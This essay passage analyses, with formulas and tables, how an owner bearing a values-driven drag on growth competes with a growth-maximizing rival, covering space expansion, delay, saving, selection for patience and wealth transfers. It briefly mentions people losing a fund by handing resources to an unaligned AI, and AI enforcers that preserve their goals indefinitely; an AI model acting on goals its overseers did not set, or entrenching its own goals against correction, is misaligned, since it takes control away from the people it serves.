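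To be safe from lasers, a defender has to give up large structures around stars and spread its people and machines over many small habitats. The commenter who expects defence to have the advantage acknowledged a similar problem as a major counterargument. If the most efficient structures are too big to dodge, even a successful defence takes a lot of resources. A civilization that cares about what it builds would sacrifice more for defence than one that doesn't mind losing its structures.

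Millidge also expects an unprepared young civilization to be far easier to destroy, and distance protects nobody in the early stages. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, and satellites orbiting the Earth could strike each other almost at once. The contest for the Sun's energy would take place at these short distances. An owner could lose that contest and so never benefit from the defender's advantage between galaxies.

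Some weapons might make territory irrelevant. Physicists have considered vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop to a lower energy state and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. The commenter who estimated 80% did not count this as ordinary warfare, and thought there was about a 40% chance that someone could trigger it. If so, an owner with a tiny share could destroy everyone else's. Preventing this would require policing everywhere, and would matter far more than a small drag on growth.

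### How much does a delay cost?

For a civilization without rivals, the numbers support Christiano's view that a few decades of delay hardly matter. If it could have reached 10 billion light-years, a delay of 30 years reduces the volume it can reach by about one part in a hundred million, and a delay of ten million years reduces it by only about 0.3%. Such a civilization could think for a very long time before sending anything out and still lose little of that volume.

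A delay matters much more when there is a rival. If two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, travel at almost the speed of light and keep whatever they reach first, a five-year delay reduces the later one's share from a half to a quarter. A delay of ten years or more leaves it with nothing, because its rival's probes reach its home system by the time its own leave. Delay matters even more between two owners who both launch from the Earth, since neither starts closer to any destination than the other.

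The delay causes a loss because the first to arrive keeps everything. If both owners agreed before any launch to divide space in proportion to their wealth, and kept the agreement, they would again lose almost nothing by pausing for decades. Without such an agreement, each has a reason to launch before working out what to launch. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk warned that nobody may be able to undo a launch. Branches of the same civilization could later destroy one another if attack is easy in space, but if defence is easy, no one could stop a distant branch that had turned cruel.

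## Can the burdened owner make up the difference?

An owner can spend heavily on the present without continually losing share of wealth. Christiano claimed that such spending gives rivals only a one-time advantage, which Wei Dai thought was too glib. If people who had thought it through would wish they had given the future more weight, the spending is a mistake even if its cost is one-time. Whether the cost is one-time depends on how they fund the spending.

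### A separate fund

Suppose an owner with a fortune of 100 earns 5% a year and wants to devote nine tenths of his resources to the present. He could spend the income from 90 and leave the other 10 to compound. Or he could spend nine tenths of the return on the whole fortune each year. Either way he spends 4.5 in the first year. The table compares the two plans with a rival who also starts with 100 and reinvests everything.

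| | Separate fund | Nine tenths of every return |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the first year | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Yearly spending after the rival's wealth has doubled ten times | 4.5 | 9 |
| Wealth at that point | 10,330 | 200 |
| Odds at that point | 0.1 | 0.002 |

Ten doublings take about 139 years. By then the second owner's spending has doubled, and in exchange he has given up 98% of the wealth he would have had under the first plan. Christiano's claim is right about the first owner but badly wrong about the second, whose odds keep falling while the first owner's stay at about 0.1.

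The first plan works only if nobody touches the fund. Wei Dai warned that the claim of a one-time advantage might fail because people's values are inconsistent over time. A person may sincerely decide to leave the 10 alone, yet later want to spend some of it every year. If he takes out 1% a year, he bears a yearly levy, and the fund's size relative to the rival's wealth halves every 69 years. If each generation inherits the fund and decides to keep only a tenth of it for the long run, the odds fall to a thousandth after three generations.

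History gives some reason for pessimism. Robin Hanson's *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* suggests that nations, religions and families may have learned long ago not to rely on big stores of wealth, because the people in charge steal them or waste them on bad plans. They instead put their efforts into winning converts, having children and fighting wars, where agents find it harder to steal the gains. An AI trustee that followed its founder's instructions exactly might guard a fund better. Christiano, replying to Wei Dai, worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and lose the whole fund.

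A separate fund doesn't help with scruples about how to make money. The 10 has to be invested too, and if the owner refuses a method that his rival uses, the fund bears the same drag as the rest of his fortune. With a 10% drag, the fund's odds fall from 0.1 to 0.05 over the ten doublings and keep falling after that.

### What the lost share paid for

An owner who spends a constant fraction of his wealth each year ends up with a vanishing share, but he has had something in return. Let the fraction be m and the return r. His wealth after t years is W₀·e^((r−m)t), and he spends m times that. To pay for a dollar of spending in year t, he needs e^(−rt) dollars today. The cost today of everything he will ever spend is therefore

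∫₀^∞ m·W₀·e^((r−m)t)·e^(−rt) dt = W₀·∫₀^∞ m·e^(−mt) dt = W₀

This is his whole fortune, whatever m is. If he stops after T years, the cost is W₀·(1 − e^(−mT)), and his odds have fallen to e^(−mT) of their starting value. So the fraction of his odds he has lost always equals the fraction of his original fortune he has used up. After 69 years, an owner who spends 1% a year has used up half his original fortune and has half his original odds. If he had spent half his fortune on the first day, he would have paid the same and received everything he paid for immediately.

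The falling share therefore reflects the spending itself and is not an additional loss. A rival who has never spent anything has a much larger fortune but has not yet achieved anything with it.

A dollar the owner spends today would have grown to about a thousand dollars after ten doublings. He may think spending it now is well worth giving that up if he is feeding hungry people. But if he would be just as happy to do the same good later, he gives up too much by spending now, and he should put off whatever can wait, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do until their expansion ends.

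None of this helps an owner whose cost is pure waste. Suppose a review delays every plan, never finds anything wrong, and imposes a 10% drag on a 5% return. The owner loses half a percent of his wealth each year, and the present value of those losses again adds up to his whole fortune, but he gets nothing in return. Refusing to use a cruel method is somewhere in between. He spares the people he would have harmed, but gives up wealth he might have used to stop his rival from harming others.

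### Saving more

A burdened owner can offset a drag by reinvesting a larger share of his remaining returns, provided his rival spends some of his own. If the rival reinvests 80% of his returns, an owner who loses a tenth of his returns to the drag must reinvest 89% of the rest to keep up, because 0.89 × 0.9 is about 0.8. The next table shows what this costs him when the two have equal wealth.

| Rival reinvests | Burdened owner must reinvest | His spending compared with the rival's |
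|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 80% |
| 80% | 89% | 50% |
| 85% | 94% | 33% |
| 90% | 100% | nothing |
| more than 90% | impossible | – |

A 10% drag can thus halve what an owner has to live on, even if he keeps his share of wealth. If a rival saves 90% of his income, the owner has to save everything to keep up. An owner with people to support has to stop keeping up long before the rival's saving rate reaches 90%, so he can't match a growth maximizer by saving more.

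A yearly levy on wealth is easier to offset when returns are high. At a 5% return, an owner who pays 1% of his wealth each year can match a rival who reinvests up to 80% of his returns. At a 50% return, he can match one who reinvests up to 98%. With a 10% drag on returns instead of a levy, the limit is 90% whatever the rate of return.

He might also try to earn income that machines can't. In an interview with Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which people paid much more for a one-of-a-kind art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. The premium depended partly on rarity, since the price of the human-made print dropped a lot when there were 500 copies. Income of this kind would work like wages, which can stop an owner's share from falling. Patel doubted that such income could keep up with the rest of the economy, because people who sell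 each other coffee and ballet also buy things that machines make, while machines don't buy coffee or ballet. A growth maximizer wouldn't buy them either, so the burdened owner would have to sell to other people like himself.

### Saving before AI arrives

Extra saving may matter most just before AI takes over most work. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some unknown date. After that date, the income that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the AI arrived. Each household therefore has a reason to become richer than the others before then.

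In the model, households start by saving about 80% of output, and one-year interest rates are between 10% and 16%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival they believe. If wealth brought no such advantage, rates would be about 3%, and households would save less than usual and even run down their capital in the first years, because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects real behaviour to be more moderate.

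The households are identical, so they all save the same amount and none increases its share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because every household would be better off if they all saved less. The comparison leaves out one possible benefit of the extra savings, which could pay for data centres and make AI arrive sooner.

If the model divides AI labour in proportion to wealth, a household with 90% of its rival's wealth on the day gets 90% as much AI labour. Maresca also considers rules that favour the rich more strongly, which would immediately turn a modest gap in wealth into a considerably larger gap in AI labour. If AI labour is proportional to the square of wealth, the same household gets 81% as much, and with the fourth power it gets 66%.

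This gives a burdened owner a reason to save hard now and act on his values later. In the model, each household keeps its allotment of AI labour permanently, so a large allotment would protect him as a steady wage would. That protection depends on Maresca's assumption that the total amount of labour is fixed. If owners can use their profits to build more AI systems, as seems more likely, a head start only delays the effect of a drag.

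### Will the patient be good?

Perhaps the burdened owner is wrong about who his rivals will be. Christiano argued in 2013 that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whether he wants to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of himself. Selfish people mostly care about what happens to them fairly soon, so they spend more and lose influence. On this argument, the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then. The economists' result that the most patient family ends up with all the capital fits this argument.

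Christiano explained why this hasn't happened already. Animals don't work backwards from distant goals, so they evolved appetites instead. People can plan, but they can't reliably pass on their values, since children develop their own and a foundation gradually takes on the values of the staff it hires. Machines could remove both obstacles. He expected selection to leave only the long-term part of human values, which he thought would be only modestly worse than his own values.

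Hanson finds evidence that patience has not prevailed so far. Investment returns have long been well above the growth rate of the economy, so any group with a long view could gain future influence cheaply by reinvesting, but few do. One of his three explanations is genetic. Because a child carries half of a parent's genes, evolution should make parents value a benefit to the next generation about half as much as one to themselves. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is a discount rate of about 2.8% a year. His second explanation is that people make terrible long-term plans, and his third, which he leans towards, is that cultures are still slowly learning how to make better ones.

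He expects the learning to succeed eventually. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he predicts that competition will keep selecting for organizations that can plan over long periods until they dominate the world. He would welcome this, because somebody would finally look after the future. But he admits that he hesitates, because the organizations might have preferences that people alive at the time don't share.

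Neil Crawford takes up that problem in *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that people who care about the future will gain influence, but points out that many of them are fanatics. Religious extremists and ethnic supremacists can have very long horizons too. He models the competition with the same kind of equation that describes the two owners' shares, in which each group grows at its own rate and its share depends on how that rate compares with the average.

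In one of Crawford's examples, altruists who care about the future start with 1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5, while everyone who cares mainly about the present grows at a rate of 1. The altruists would take over if these were the only two groups, but a third group, of fanatics, starts with 0.2% and grows at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then falls. After 20 steps it is back to about 1%, and the fanatics have nearly everything else.

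Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to grow faster than the altruists forever. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns growing faster than the altruists, while the other nine shrink. The altruists start with 5% of the population and have more than 90% after a single round. An owner with a steady advantage over the average can therefore gain share even if some rival is always growing faster.

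His other objection is closer to the burdened owner's problem. People who care a great deal about the future have more reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because they know they may be wrong about the consequences and about what they should want. Someone with short horizons may reshape institutions for his own benefit without hesitating, and the effects can last for centuries. Such hesitation is itself a values tax, which fanatics avoid. They are also more willing to seize power by force. Crawford concludes only that we should be deeply uncertain about who will win.

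The economists who expect machines to replace labour are less optimistic about patience than Christiano. When Patel shared the essay he wrote with Trammell, he predicted that full automation would probably leave the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors in control of all the galaxies, and he called this a problem without an obvious solution. Christiano also expects patient investors to come out ahead, but he trusts them more than Patel does.

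Patience helps the burdened owner only if he is more patient than his rival. An altruist who reinvests nearly everything can outgrow a selfish rival who spends half of his returns, even with a 10% drag. But he can't keep up with a growth maximizer, who spends nothing, however patient he is.

### A transfer from the rival

If the burdened owner can't grow as fast as his rival, a regular payment from the rival could still hold the shares steady. Let s be the burdened owner's share of their combined wealth, d the gap between their growth rates, and x the fraction of the rival's wealth that goes to the burdened owner each year. The payment lowers the rival's growth rate by x. For every dollar the burdened owner has, the rival has (1 − s)/s dollars, so the payment raises the burdened owner's growth rate by x(1 − s)/s. The shares stay constant when the two effects together close the gap:

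x + x(1 − s)/s = d

The left side simplifies to x/s, so x = s·d. With equal fortunes and a gap of half a percentage point, the rival has to pay 0.25% of his wealth each year. If he earns 5%, both fortunes grow at 4.75% after the payment. The table lists the payment for other shares at the same gap.

| Burdened owner's share | Yearly payment, as a fraction of the rival's wealth | The same payment, as a fraction of the burdened owner's wealth |
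|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.495% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.495% |

Preserving a small share costs little. A rival who owns 99% of everything could keep the other owner at 1% forever by giving up 0.005% of his wealth a year. That takes hardly any goodwill, but a growth maximizer has none, and Trammell and Patel likewise set aside the possibility that the rich will become unprecedentedly philanthropic.

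If the law fixes the payment at x, the burdened owner's share moves towards x/d. His share rises when it is below that level, because the payment is then large compared with his wealth, and falls when it is above. With a payment of 0.25% and a gap of half a percentage point, his share would take about 390 years to rise from 10% to 40%.

The right payment changes if growth speeds up. At a 50% return, a 10% drag puts the burdened owner's return five points below the rival's, and a payment of 0.25% would then preserve a share of only 5%. A tax on the rival's returns adjusts by itself. With a 10% drag, taking 5% of his returns holds the shares equal whether those returns are 5% or 50%. If the burdened owner's cost is a yearly levy, the gap doesn't change with returns, so a payment set as a fixed percentage of wealth works better.

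A government could hardly tax people for lacking scruples, but it could tax all wealth at one rate and divide the revenue equally. With two owners and a gap of half a percentage point, a rate of 0.375% would keep the burdened owner at a quarter of the total wealth, and a rate of 1.2% would keep him at 40%. No rate could keep him at half, because two equally rich owners would each get back exactly what they paid, and the gap would remain.

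A transfer is also awkward for an owner who refuses to use a cruel method, because he would be living partly on its profits while his rival kept using it. He would presumably prefer a ban on the method, which would end both the cruelty and his disadvantage.

### Who could make the rival pay?

Christiano thought that a majority might win back a one-time advantage, for example by taxing savers. He also pointed out that a large coalition of humans wouldn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because it could stop the minority from doing something bad. In his example the humans start with 99% of all resources, which should be enough to do that.

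The burdened owners have to change the rules while they still hold a majority of the wealth. With a 10% drag and a 5% return, they have about 920 years, or about 780 if the change takes a two-thirds majority. At a 50% return, they have a tenth as long. The deadline may be later if political power depends on votes rather than wealth, since they could be poor and still outnumber their rivals. But their share would barely move for most of that time, so changing the rules wouldn't seem urgent.

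In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what could keep competition from deciding the future. A world government or strong cooperation between states could do this, and either could also collect a transfer. A strong advantage for defenders would let each owner ignore the competition and keep what they have, but it wouldn't make a rival pay anything.

Cooperation sometimes works without a government. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots in the 1970s, drew lots for them and moved over by one spot each day. They watched each other and needed no outside authority. But the fishers all stood to gain from preventing overfishing. A growth maximizer only loses from a transfer, so he has no reason to join unless he would lose more by refusing.

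Even if he agreed, he might not keep his word. Assadi explains that businesses can rely on each other's promises because courts enforce contracts, but nobody can hold sovereign states to theirs. A promise to pay is worth little if the payer expects to become strong enough to ignore it. But Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems could enforce laws and preserve their own goals indefinitely, partly by resetting any system whose goals drift. A majority could set up such an enforcer while still in power.

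The enforcer would have to last as long as growth does, because the burdened owner's share starts falling again once the payments stop. Assadi notes that even a world government that survived for a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

### Where the capital might go

The rival could also move his wealth to avoid taxes. A post on the trending-topics page of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, argues that taxing capital is pointless if owners can put their future investments in countries with lower taxes. Capital made up of robots that build more robots could grow so fast that tax havens would soon produce most of the world's output.

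This could happen even if no existing factories moved to havens. Suppose havens hold 1% of the world's capital and receive all new investment from now on. They will hold more than half by the time the total doubles, which takes about 14 years at 5% growth and less than a year and a half at 50%.

A low tax gives most people little reason to leave. If moving costs 5% of a fortune and saves 0.25% a year, it takes about 20 years to pay for itself, and many owners wouldn't bother. A growth maximizer would move, because the loss from moving happens once and the tax recurs. So growth maximizers, whom the tax is meant to restrain, are the most likely to escape it.

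Countries that levied the tax could refuse to trade with havens. That might work while they produced most of what the havens needed. If they waited until the havens had the larger economy, a break in trade would probably hurt them more than it hurt the havens.
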